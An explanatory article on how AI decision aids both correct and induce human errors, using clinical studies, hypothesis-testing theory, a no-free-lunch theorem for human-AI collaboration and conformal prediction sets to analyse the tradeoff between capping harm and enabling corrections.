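# Preventing AI-Induced Errors and Enabling AI-Driven Corrections: How Far the Two Conflict

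## What are AI-induced errors and AI-driven corrections?

People who make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), such as doctors or loan officers, sometimes change their answers because of it. The *unaided judgment* is the answer a person gives, or would have given, without the AI. An *AI-driven correction* occurs when the unaided judgment was wrong and the final decision, made with the AI, is right. An *AI-induced error* occurs when the unaided judgment was right and the final decision is wrong.

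Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients without a doctor, examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and took it for a cold. A yellow box then appeared on the computer with a message to check the boy's heart, because his heart rate was high. The stethoscope picked up a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The message came from AI Consult, a tool that runs the clinician's notes through GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024.

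An earlier version of the same tool, used in the same chain of clinics, also induced errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed antibiotics inappropriately. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 consultations for the study judged that the tool gave harmful advice in 115 of them, and that at least part of this advice reached the final notes in 67. In 118 consultations, the tool wholly or partly removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes.

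Clinic records don't fully show what the clinician would have done alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The three least experienced radiologists rated the vessel "certainly" free of aneurysm in 19 of their 30 readings without the false mark, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" isn't yet a wrong diagnosis, but they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of the readings with the false mark, compared with 9 without it.

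### The four-cell table

Each decision falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the unaided judgment was right and whether the final decision was right. The counts below come from *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which physicians diagnosed cases before and after help from a language model, 1,680 times in all.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
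|---|---|---|
| **Unaided judgment right** | Right answer kept: 808 | AI-induced error: 0 |
| **Unaided judgment wrong** | AI-driven correction: 435 | Error that remains: 437 |

The *harm rate* is the share of right unaided judgments that the AI turns wrong. In the top row, this is 0 out of 808. The *correction rate* is the share of wrong unaided judgments that the AI turns right. In the bottom row, this is 435 out of 872, or about 50%. A *harm cap* is an upper limit on the harm rate, set in advance.

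A zero in the top right cell is unusual. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. With GPT-4o, people went from wrong to right on 29% of the tasks and from right to wrong on 8.6%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. These are shares of all tasks, so they understate the harm as defined above. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time, so 8.6% of all tasks is roughly 15% of the answers they got right alone, and 12.3% is about 22%. The conversion is rough because the right-to-wrong rates come from a fitted statistical model and the 55.5% comes from raw answers.

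The table doesn't show whether the AI was right. Most induced errors presumably start with wrong advice, but not all do, so the harm rate is not the same as the AI's error rate. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, a contribution to a debate about AI in medical diagnosis, lists all eight combinations of whether the physician, the AI and the final answer were right or wrong. In 3.9% of the cases in its dataset, the physician and the AI were both right but the physician still switched to a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because the AI's explanation looked unrealistic.

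### Why a better decision-maker needs a more selective AI

Suppose people are right with probability *p*, the harm rate is *h* and the correction rate is *c*. Of all decisions, a share *p* starts out right, and the AI spoils *ph*. A share 1 − *p* starts out wrong, and the AI fixes (1 − *p*)*c*. Decisions in the other two cells don't change. So

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *ph*.

This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any system. It is useful because the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. The table shows an AI with a harm rate of 3% and a correction rate of 40% applied to 1,000 decisions. The last column gives the harm rate at which gains and losses would cancel if the correction rate stayed at 40%.

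| Right without the AI | Spoiled | Fixed | Net change | Break-even harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 27 | 40 | +13 | 4.4% |
| 970 | 29 | 12 | −17 | 1.2% |
| 990 | 30 | 4 | −26 | 0.4% |

The AI has the same correction and harm rates in every row, but it helps people who are right 900 times in 1,000 and does net damage to people who are right 970 times, because the second group has only 30 mistakes to fix and 970 right answers to lose. The AI breaks even at *p* = *c*/(*c* + *h*), here about 93%. It helps only when the ratio of its correction rate to its harm rate is higher than the person's odds of being right. This AI's ratio is 13 to 1, which is above the odds for someone who is right 90% of the time (9 to 1) but below the odds for someone who is right 97% of the time (about 32 to 1).

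The same calculation applies when language models revise their own answers, with the model's first answer in place of the unaided judgment. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the equivalent formula and calls the result a base-rate effect, because when most first answers are right, even a small harm rate can cancel a much larger correction rate.

The example assumes that *h* and *c* stay constant while *p* changes, but with people they may not. The most experienced radiologists in the aneurysm study seemed unaffected by the false marks. They rated 19 of 30 spots "certainly" clear both with and without the software. Skilled people may be harder to mislead, but the mistakes they still make are probably the hard ones, which an AI may also miss, and this would lower the correction rate. The formula also counts every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

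### What an average hides

Most evaluations report only the change in accuracy, but different combinations of AI-driven corrections and AI-induced errors can produce the same change. If people are right 80% of the time, an AI could raise accuracy by five points by correcting 25% of their mistakes and spoiling none of their right answers, or by correcting 65% of their mistakes and spoiling 10% of their right answers. In 1,000 cases, the first AI corrects 50 mistakes and causes none, while the second corrects 130 and causes 80. If each case is a patient's diagnosis, the second AI leads to a wrong diagnosis for 80 patients who would have received the right one without it.

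Randomized trials have the same limitation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult on more than 9,000 patients. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis, but treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the control group, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Because each patient saw a clinician either with the tool or without it, the trial can estimate the net effect but can't sort patients into the four cells.

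An average can stay nearly the same while results for some questions or readers change substantially. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of human raters scored 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with one kind of AI help, and 64.5% with another. On the questions that the model got wrong, however, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first kind of help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. On the questions that the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of these changes. In the aneurysm study, *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom readers correctly clear, was 0.79 both with and without the software. It fell from 0.81 to 0.66 among the least experienced readers and rose in the other two groups, but with so few readers,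 none of these changes was statistically significant.

AI advice can clearly improve people's results on average yet consistently worsen them on one kind of case. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed AI recommendations with explanations and could not reply. On average, people with the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. Yet on every question that the AI got wrong, people did worse with it than without it. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a small pilot with general practitioners, found that wrong advice about skin lesions cut the share of correct diagnoses by 24 points, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7.

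### Operating points, advice and overrides

Most such systems compute a score for each case and intervene when it passes a threshold. The *operating point* is the chosen threshold together with the harm rate and correction rate it produces. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) used software supplied with four operating points. The first raised the fewest false alarms and the fourth missed the fewest cancers.

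Two human readers first judged each of 10,889 women's mammograms without seeing the AI's results. The software, at the less strict of its two settings, then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled for further tests. Human reviewers looked again, recalled 55 of them, and found 11 cancers, which count as corrections. The other 44 women had extra tests without a cancer diagnosis, and they count as mild induced errors unless a cancer is found later. In the researchers' simulation, extra review at the stricter setting would have found ten of the 11 cancers and raised the recall rate by 9.3% instead of 11.3%.

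Some operating points are bad because another setting or a better rule would lower the harm rate without reducing corrections. The remaining points form the *frontier*, where neither rate can improve without the other getting worse, given the information available. The shape of the frontier is a question for statistical theory.

An *override* replaces the person's answer with the AI's, whether automatically or because the person accepts the advice. (Much of the literature uses the word the other way round. For Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, it is the human who overrides the machine.) With an AI that overrules people automatically, the threshold alone settles both rates. With an AI that only advises, a second factor comes in. Leaving aside the odd case where good advice backfires, the harm rate is then

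(chance that the AI contradicts a right answer) × (chance that the person gives way),

and the correction rate is the chance that the AI offers the right answer to someone who is wrong, times the chance that this person accepts it. The two chances of acceptance can differ, and the system does best when people give way only to good advice. The breast screening reviewers came fairly close to this. Had the software been able to recall women by itself, all 1,345 would have gone for further tests. The reviewers spared 1,290 of them, although nobody will know until later follow-up whether they also waved through some cancers.

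People don't always filter AI advice well. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians in the Kenyan records acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Both percentages are shares of the advice given, so neither is a harm rate or a correction rate, which would start from the clinicians' unaided judgment.

### Two meanings of complementarity

Papers on this subject often state their goal as *complementarity*, but they define it differently. The term more commonly means that a human and an AI together do better than either would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that the final decisions be better than the AI's would be without a human.

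Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, use *complementarity* differently, to mean that the AI recovers the right answer in cases where the person missed it. This is correction as defined above. They pair it with *counterfactual harm*, which means that a case turns out worse than it would have without the AI. A user of their method sets a maximum harm rate and a minimum correction rate.

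A system can do well in the second sense and fail in the first. Say a doctor is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and an AI, alone, in 900. If the AI fixes half of the doctor's mistakes and spoils 3% of the right answers, the pair gets 829 right, which is 129 more than the doctor alone but 71 fewer than the AI alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in practice. It compares several medical settings and finds that the AI corrected humans in every one. In four of them, including the reading of heart traces and MRI scans, the team still did not beat its better member. That member was the AI in all four, and the humans did not correct enough of its mistakes.

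Complementarity in the team sense matters to someone deciding whether to keep a human involved at all. The rates of AI-induced errors and AI-driven corrections matter more to someone who has already decided to give people an AI adviser or to let an AI overrule them. An AI can meet any cap on AI-induced errors by never intervening, but then it corrects nothing. The question is whether such a cap must also reduce AI-driven corrections and, if so, by how much and who should decide.

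## Must a limit on harm reduce corrections?

A limit on harm must usually reduce corrections. If an AI already makes the best possible use of imperfect evidence, it can lower its harm rate only by overriding less often, and some of the overrides it gives up would have been corrections. An AI that wastes part of its evidence can cut harm without losing any corrections by using that evidence. Both results come from the theory of statistical tests.

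Assume for now that each question has two possible answers, such as ill or healthy, and that the AI overrides automatically. With two answers, replacing a wrong one always produces the right one.

### Overriding as a hypothesis test

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a default assumption that the tester gives up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Here the null hypothesis is that the person is right. The AI examines its evidence, including the case and the person's answer, and either leaves the answer alone or rejects it. Rejecting a correct answer is an AI-induced error. Statisticians call the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis the test's *size*, which here is the harm rate. They call the probability of rejecting a false one the test's *power*, which here is the correction rate.

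The framework comes from Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They observed that the two kinds of error can "rarely be eliminated completely", and recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Requiring more votes protects the innocent but frees more of the guilty. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control and minimise the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

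They also saw a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps mistakes rare in the long run but doesn't settle whether any particular hypothesis is true. A harm cap likewise limits the average harm but doesn't guarantee that any one patient will be unharmed.

### The best rule under a harm cap

Many rules satisfy a harm cap of 5%. The AI could override 5% of all answers at random, for example, which would spoil 5% of the right answers and fix 5% of the wrong ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the rule that fixes the most. It relies on the *likelihood ratio*:

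likelihood ratio = (probability of this evidence if the person is wrong) ÷ (probability of this evidence if the person is right).

If a pattern on a scan appears in 6% of the cases a doctor gets wrong and 1% of the cases the doctor gets right, its likelihood ratio is 6. Under the best rule, the AI overrides the doctor whenever the ratio exceeds a threshold, *k*, which is set as low as the limit on harm allows.

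Overriding the doctor whenever the scan shows that pattern adds one percentage point of harm and six points of corrections. A different pattern, found in 4% of the doctor's wrong cases and 2% of the right ones, would add two points of harm and only four of corrections. To get the most corrections under a fixed cap on harm, overrides should start with the patterns that have the highest likelihood ratio, which is the amount of correction gained per unit of harm.

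The proof makes this precise. Write *R*(*x*) for the probability of evidence *x* when the person is right, and *W*(*x*) for its probability when the person is wrong. The likelihood-ratio rule overrides when *W*(*x*) − *kR*(*x*) is positive. Let its harm rate be *h* and its correction rate *c*, and compare it with any other rule, with rates *h*′ and *c*′. Wherever only the likelihood-ratio rule overrides, *W*(*x*) − *kR*(*x*) is positive. Wherever only the other rule overrides, it is zero or negative. So the likelihood-ratio rule collects at least as much of this quantity in total, which means that *c* − *kh* ≥ *c*′ − *kh*′, or

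*c*′ ≤ *c* + *k*(*h*′ − *h*).

If the other rule does no more harm (*h*′ ≤ *h*), then it can't make more corrections (*c*′ ≤ *c*).

When the evidence sorts cases into a few large groups, the budget may run out partway through one of them, and the rule must then override a random fraction of the cases in that group. Finding the best rule without randomising can be much harder. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) study systems that pass some cases to a human expert. They show that when the expert can take only a limited number of cases, finding the best rule without randomising is as hard as the knapsack problem of filling a bag with items that can't be cut up, which no known method always solves quickly. The rule doesn't need to randomise if the AI's scores vary continuously.

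In practice, the AI doesn't need to compute likelihood ratios. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) show that, for yes-or-no classification in general, a threshold on the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a threshold on a probability. Here, that is the probability that the person is wrong, given everything the AI knows, including the person's answer. It differs from the AI's confidence in its own answer, which the AI may have calculated without considering who disagrees with it.

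### The shape of the frontier

The inequality at the end of the proof holds for every rule, including rules that do more harm. So if we plot the harm rate horizontally and the correction rate vertically, no rule lies above the line with slope *k* through the likelihood-ratio rule's point. The frontier touches a line like this at each of its points and never crosses it, so the frontier is *concave*, climbing steeply at first and then flattening.

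The curve's slope at any point is the threshold *k*. Where the slope is 10, allowing one more percentage point of harm adds roughly ten points of corrections. The slope is highest at the strict end, where the AI overrides only on its strongest evidence.

Because the frontier is concave, an AI that meets a tighter cap by halving its harm rate along the frontier keeps at least half of its corrections. It could halve both rates by tossing a coin before each override to decide whether to go ahead, and the best rule with the same harm rate makes at least as many corrections.

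An AI that overrides every answer has a harm rate and a correction rate of 100%, so the frontier ends at a correction rate of 100%. Because the frontier is concave, it must keep rising until it reaches that rate. So if an AI on the frontier is at its harm cap and some mistakes remain uncorrected, lowering the cap always reduces the share of mistakes it corrects.

The effect on accuracy also depends on the slope. The break-even condition compares the person's odds of being right with the ratio of correction rate to harm rate across all overrides. Whether loosening the cap slightly improves accuracy depends only on the overrides it adds, and for those the ratio is the slope. Once the slope drops below the person's odds, the added overrides spoil more answers than they fix, even if the AI still improves accuracy overall. Accuracy therefore peaks where the slope equals the odds.

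### A worked example

Suppose the AI condenses its evidence into a single score. The scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the person is right and on 1.5 when the person is wrong. The two curves overlap a good deal, so a score of 1 could easily come from either. A higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, so the best rule is to override when the score passes a threshold.

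With a harm cap of 5%, the threshold is 1.645, because 5% of a standard bell curve centred on 0 lies above that point. The scores for wrong answers centre slightly below the threshold, so 44% of them exceed it. The correction rate is Φ(*d* − *t*), where *t* is the threshold, *d* is the distance between the two centres, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. The table applies this formula to 1,000 decisions by people who are right 80% of the time.

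| Harm cap | Correction rate | Slope | Spoiled | Fixed | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 10.6 | 8 | 41 | 3.3 points |
| 5% | 44% | 3.8 | 40 | 88 | 4.8 points |
| 10% | 59% | 2.2 | 80 | 117 | 3.7 points |

Loosening the cap from 5% to 10% fixes 29 more wrong answers but spoils 40 more right ones, so accuracy falls even though corrections rise. The people in the example are right with odds of 4 to 1, so accuracy peaks where the slope falls to 4, at a harm rate of about 4.7%. At a harm rate of about 18%, the AI no longer improves accuracy, and beyond that people would do better without it.

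Tightening the cap from 5% to 1% prevents 32 induced errors but loses 47 corrections. This lowers accuracy, though someone who considers an induced error worse than a missed correction may still prefer the tighter cap. Removing the last percentage point of harm sacrifices the most corrections. With evidence like this, only a cap that allows no overrides would bring harm to zero, and it would also lose the remaining 20% of corrections.

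The best cap also depends on who is using the AI. For people who are right 97% of the time, accuracy peaks at a harm rate of about 0.1%, if the scores behave the same way. In every 1,000 answers, an AI that used all of a 1% cap would correct about 6 and spoil about 10.

Better evidence changes the frontier itself, so harm can fall while corrections rise. If the two bell curves are 2.5 apart instead of 1.5, a harm cap of 1% allows a correction rate of about 57%, compared with 44% under a 5% cap with the weaker evidence. The new frontier still has a tradeoff, since relaxing its cap to 5% would allow a correction rate of about 80%.

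Not all new evidence helps at every cap. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that information has value for a decision only if it can move someone's belief across the threshold for acting. They studied the reverse arrangement, in which a model decides and can consult a radiologist, using 500 chest X-rays and five radiologists. In the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, consulting the radiologist would have left the decision unchanged 11% of the time if the model acted on probabilities above one half, and 97% of the time if the threshold was five sixths. A strict harm cap also sets an extreme threshold, so an extra test might raise the correction rate under a 10% cap but not under a 1% cap, if its results are never strong enough to justify an override under the 1% cap.

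### When a tighter cap costs nothing

Lowering a cap on harm can leave corrections unchanged if the AI's harm rate is already below the new cap. In the example, an AI designed to maximise accuracy would have a harm rate of 4.7% even without a cap, so lowering its cap from 10% to 5% would change nothing. Charusaie and Samadi's general solution also covers this case, since when a constraint doesn't bind, the same rule remains the best one under a somewhat stricter limit.

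Perfect evidence also removes the tradeoff. If the scores for right and wrong answers never overlap, the AI can fix every mistake without spoiling any right answers, even under a cap of zero. Evidence can also be perfect for only some cases. Neyman and Pearson mention the question of whether a bag contains a black ball. Drawing one proves that it does, but drawing only white balls doesn't settle the question. With such evidence, an AI could correct some mistakes without risk, but the usual tradeoff would apply to the others.

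The most useful case in practice is a system below its frontier. Human decisions can fall well short of what the available data allow. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) analysed free check-ups in China at which doctors judged whether couples were at high risk of an abnormal birth. An algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors with enough statistical certainty to justify replacing them. In separate test data, replacing those doctors with the algorithm raised the share of abnormal births flagged by 46.6% and lowered the share of normal births wrongly flagged by 10.1%. These rates concern births rather than overrides, but they involve the same kind of trade-off.

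Feng and colleagues warn, however, that such gaps can arise simply because the members of a group use different thresholds. Some doctors in their data flagged almost everyone and others almost no one. Even if all of them were as well informed as the algorithm, their average would lie below its curve, because the average of different points on a concave curve lies below the curve.

The same can happen with an AI that overrides people. Suppose two clinics of equal size use the AI from the example, one with a harm cap of 1% and the other with 10%. Together they have a harm rate of 5.5% and a correction rate of about 40%. If both used the same threshold, they could make just as many corrections with a combined harm rate of 3.9%, but the stricter clinic's patients would face more induced errors than before.

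The number of corrections lost also depends on which AI answers people stop accepting. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelance workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. Workers who knew that an evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the control group. They didn't become more selective about when to switch, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. In the worked example, if an AI with a 10% harm rate dropped half of its overrides at random, its harm rate would fall to 5% and its correction rate to 29%. Raising the threshold instead would give the same harm rate and a correction rate of 44%.

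Some conflicts come from the AI's design. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) considers a single model that must match people's judgments on some cases and make up for their mistakes on others. If different models are best at these two jobs and people sometimes err, no single model can be best at both. It recommends *ensembles*, which combine several models. This tradeoff comes from making one model do both jobs, so it may be avoidable, unlike the tradeoff along the frontier.

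### More than two possible answers

When a doctor chooses among many diagnoses, an AI must both recognize that the doctor is wrong and name the right diagnosis to correct the mistake. If it replaces one wrong diagnosis with another, that counts as neither an induced error nor a correction, although the new mistake may be worse for the patient.

Suppose a doctor's diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right for each of two patients. For the first patient, one alternative has a 60% chance, and for the second, seven alternatives have a 10% chance each. A score based only on the probability that the doctor is wrong would treat the two patients alike. But replacing the diagnosis with one of these alternatives has a 60% chance of a correction for the first patient and only 10% for the second, with a 30% chance of an induced error for each.

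The budget argument still works if the AI counts only the corrections it would really make. The score to threshold becomes

(probability that the best alternative is right) ÷ (probability that the person's answer is right).

The new score is 2 for the first patient and one third for the second. When there are only two possible answers, the best alternative is right whenever the person is wrong, so the score gives the same ranking as before. The correction rate also has a ceiling, because even with no harm cap, the AI can correct only the mistakes for which its best alternative is right.

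Charusaie and Samadi prove a general version of the lemma for any number of answers plus the option of leaving the decision to the human. Each option's score is its contribution to the goal minus a multiple of its contribution to the constraint, and the system picks the option with the highest score. If there are several constraints, each gets its own multiple. If there is only one, a search easily finds the right multiple, because raising it moves the constrained quantity in only one direction. Their examples of constraints are fairness rules and limits on experts' time. A harm cap fits the same formula once the person's answer is part of the evidence. When the goal is to make corrections, the formula gives the ratio above.

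All of this assumes that the AI must give a single answer. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that if the AI can offer a list of candidates instead, the best rule has two thresholds.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

To find the likelihood-ratio rule, a designer needs to know how often each kind of evidence occurs when the person is right and when they are wrong. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) ask what a designer can guarantee without knowing this.

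Peng and colleagues consider two or more agents, such as a doctor and an AI, who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each agent is *calibrated*, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70%. On its own, each agent would answer yes whenever its probability is above one half. A fixed rule turns the agents' probabilities into a final answer, using no randomness and no other information. Examples are averaging the probabilities and following the most confident agent. They call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent.

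This is a weak requirement, since a team that meets it may still do worse than its better member. Yet the theorem shows that the only reliable rules always follow the same agent, except possibly when another agent is completely certain. There is also a trivial exception for an agent who is exactly undecided. Every other rule does worse than all of the agents in some settings.

A small example shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI assess 16 patients, and the team averages their probabilities.

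| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ill | 75% | 20% | 47.5% |
| 1 | Healthy | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Both are calibrated. Three of the four patients to whom the doctor gives 75% are ill, as are three of the 15 to whom the AI gives 20%. The doctor is right about 15 of the 16 patients. The AI calls everyone healthy and is right about 13. The average of their two probabilities is below one half for every patient, so the team also calls everyone healthy and is right about 13. If we add 16 more patients for whom the doctor and the AI swap roles, each is right about 28 of the 32, but the team is right about only 26. Compared with the doctor alone, the team makes three induced errors and one correction.

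The general proof follows the same plan. If a rule doesn't always follow the doctor, it contradicts the doctor at some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build a set of cases around that pair in which the rule's answer is always wrong, and add more cases to keep both agents calibrated. On this set, the rule does worse than the doctor and no better than the AI. If the rule doesn't always follow the AI either, they can build a second set on which it does worse than the AI and no better than the doctor. Mixing the two sets produces a setting in which the rule does worse than both the doctor and the AI.

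The theorem leaves room for a better rule in this example. Someone with records of both sets of probabilities and the outcomes would notice that patients are ill exactly when neither the doctor nor the AI gives 0%. A rule based on this pattern gets all 32 patients right, correcting all four of the doctor's mistakes and inducing no errors. Calibration alone doesn't show how to combine the probabilities this way. For that, a designer needs *joint data*, which show how the person's judgments, the AI's judgments and the truth go together. Peng and colleagues say that methods which learn when to trust each agent succeed because they use such data. Voting methods can succeed without it if the voters' judgments are independent, but nobody can generally ensure this for a human and an AI.

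The theorem's exception for certainty suggests that an AI could leave decisions to the person and override only obvious errors. Peng and colleagues give the example of line calls in tennis and offside calls in soccer, where the algorithm sometimes decides only the cases in which it is certain. A calibrated AI is never wrong when it is certain, so these overrides do no harm. Being 95% sure isn't enough. Suppose an AI is 95% sure in 1,000 cases and wrong in 50 of them. If the person is right every time, and so disagrees with the AI only in those 50, every override is an induced error.

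Even then, if a calibrated AI overrides only when it is at least 99% sure, at most 1% of all decisions can become AI-induced errors, because each such error requires the AI to be wrong. For people who are right 80% of the time, this keeps the harm rate at or below 1.25%. A designer can therefore guarantee a harm cap despite the theorem, provided that the AI stays calibrated in use. Without joint data, however, the designer can't guarantee that the AI will correct more answers than it spoils.

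The theorem concerns guarantees across all possible settings, so people and AI may still do better together in a particular hospital or on a particular task. It also covers only yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. When the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging is reliable. Whether the theorem extends to questions with more than two answers is an open problem.

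Joint data may also show that there is little to gain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how human and AI errors must correlate for a combination of human and AI to outperform either alone. Current models didn't naturally meet these conditions on a range of forecasting benchmarks, and prompting them to make different errors from people had limited effect.

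A further obstacle is information that only the person has, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse systems that assign each case to either a person or a model. Such a system must identify the cases where the person is better. This becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more fine-grained, and impossible in general when that expertise depends on something the system can't observe. An AI that overrides people has one advantage, because it sees the person's answer before it acts, and the answer reflects some of the hidden information. But the answer alone doesn't show whether the doctor was nearly certain or almost guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues point to earlier work that addresses this by calibrating the AI's probabilities against the person's stated confidence.

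## What changes when the AI offers several answers instead of one?

An AI that offers a list of answers can keep a person's right answer and also add one the person missed. It can therefore meet both a strict limit on harm and a high target for corrections, which an AI that gives one answer usually can't. But the lists are longer, and the conflict returns when someone has to pick one answer.

### Prediction sets and conformal calibration

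A *prediction set* is a list of candidate answers that contains the true one with a stated probability (the *coverage*), such as 90%. A doctor might receive "flu, pneumonia or bronchitis" for one patient and just "flu" for another. Statisticians have studied such sets since the 1940s, according to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026).

*Conformal calibration* is a common way to build these lists of answers. It requires past cases with known answers and an AI that scores how unusual each possible answer would be. A simple score is one minus the AI's probability for the answer, so an answer with a probability of 80% scores 0.2. For example, a designer with 99 past cases sorts the scores of the true answers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. For each new patient, the AI lists every answer that scores at or below the cutoff.

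If the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, the score of the true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the 99 old scores. In 90 of those places it falls at or below the cutoff, so the list contains the truth 90% of the time. This holds even if the AI's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor AI often gives true answers bad scores, which raises the cutoff and lengthens the lists, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time. The length of a list therefore shows how informative the AI's predictions are, and *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) derives bounds that connect shorter lists to the information gained.

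The 90% is an average over all patients. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) contrasts this *marginal* coverage with *conditional* coverage, which would have to hold for each kind of patient separately. If half the lists have one entry and contain the truth 80% of the time, and the longer lists always contain it, marginal coverage is still 90%. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a system that acts alone when its list has one entry and passes longer lists to a human expert. The paper warns that even a one-entry list can be wrong, because the guarantee doesn't hold separately for each list length.

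### Keeping right answers and adding missed ones

In a framework from October 2025, Noorani and colleagues start with a list that the person has written. A doctor who names a single diagnosis has a list of one. The AI can strike entries from this list and add others, subject to two requirements:

- If the person's list contains the true answer, the final list must keep it with probability at least 1 − *ε*.
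- If the person's list lacks the true answer, the final list must add it with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

Here *ε* caps harm and 1 − *δ* is the minimum correction rate, but both apply to the list rather than to a final decision. Removing the correct answer from the list counts as harm, and adding it counts as a correction. Of the editing methods that meet both requirements, the best one produces the shortest lists on average.

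Noorani and colleagues prove that the best rule uses two thresholds. The AI keeps an answer from the person's list if the answer's probability of being true passes one threshold, and adds an answer of its own if that answer's probability passes the other.

Suppose a doctor lists flu and a cold as possible diagnoses. The AI gives flu a probability of 55%, pneumonia 30%, bronchitis 10% and a cold 5%. If the threshold is 3% for keeping the doctor's entries and 20% for adding new ones, the final list is flu, a cold and pneumonia. Bronchitis is twice as likely as a cold but stays off the list because the doctor didn't name it. These thresholds suit a strict harm cap and a modest correction target. A higher correction target would lower the threshold for additions, and a looser harm cap would raise the threshold for the doctor's entries, so the AI would remove more of them.

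The proof resembles the budget argument for the best rule under a harm cap. Each entry adds one item to the list and has some probability of being the truth, so the AI reaches a required coverage with the fewest entries by taking the most probable ones first. It needs two thresholds because the doctor's entries count only toward the requirement to keep right answers, and the AI's additions count only toward the requirement to supply missed ones.

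The threshold for additions also determines how many answers the AI must add to make one more correction. At a threshold of 20%, the least likely additions have a one in five chance of being true, so the AI must add five of them, on average, to recover one missed answer. At a threshold of 2%, it must add fifty.

The theorem assumes that the person's list depends only on information the AI also has. If the list also reflects the person's private knowledge, the same proof works once the AI's probabilities are conditioned on the list.

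### Calibrating the thresholds

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Noorani and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal calibration on past cases. They calibrate separately on cases where the person's list contained the correct answer and cases where it didn't.

Suppose a hospital has records of 499 patients whose doctors listed the right diagnosis and 99 whose doctors missed it. To cap harm at 2%, the designer sorts the scores of the 499 right diagnoses that the doctors listed and uses the 490th as the cutoff for keeping doctors' entries. To reach a correction rate of 70%, the designer sorts the scores of the 99 missed diagnoses and uses the 70th as the cutoff for additions. For new patients from the same population, the AI then has at least a 98% chance of keeping a right diagnosis that the doctors listed and at least a 70% chance of adding one they missed. If no scores tie, these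 probabilities exceed their targets by at most 0.2 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

These guarantees hold on average over all the records the hospital might have collected. With only 99 missed diagnoses in its records, a particular hospital will typically get a correction rate that differs from 70% by four or five points. Better doctors miss fewer diagnoses, which makes the correction rate harder to set precisely.

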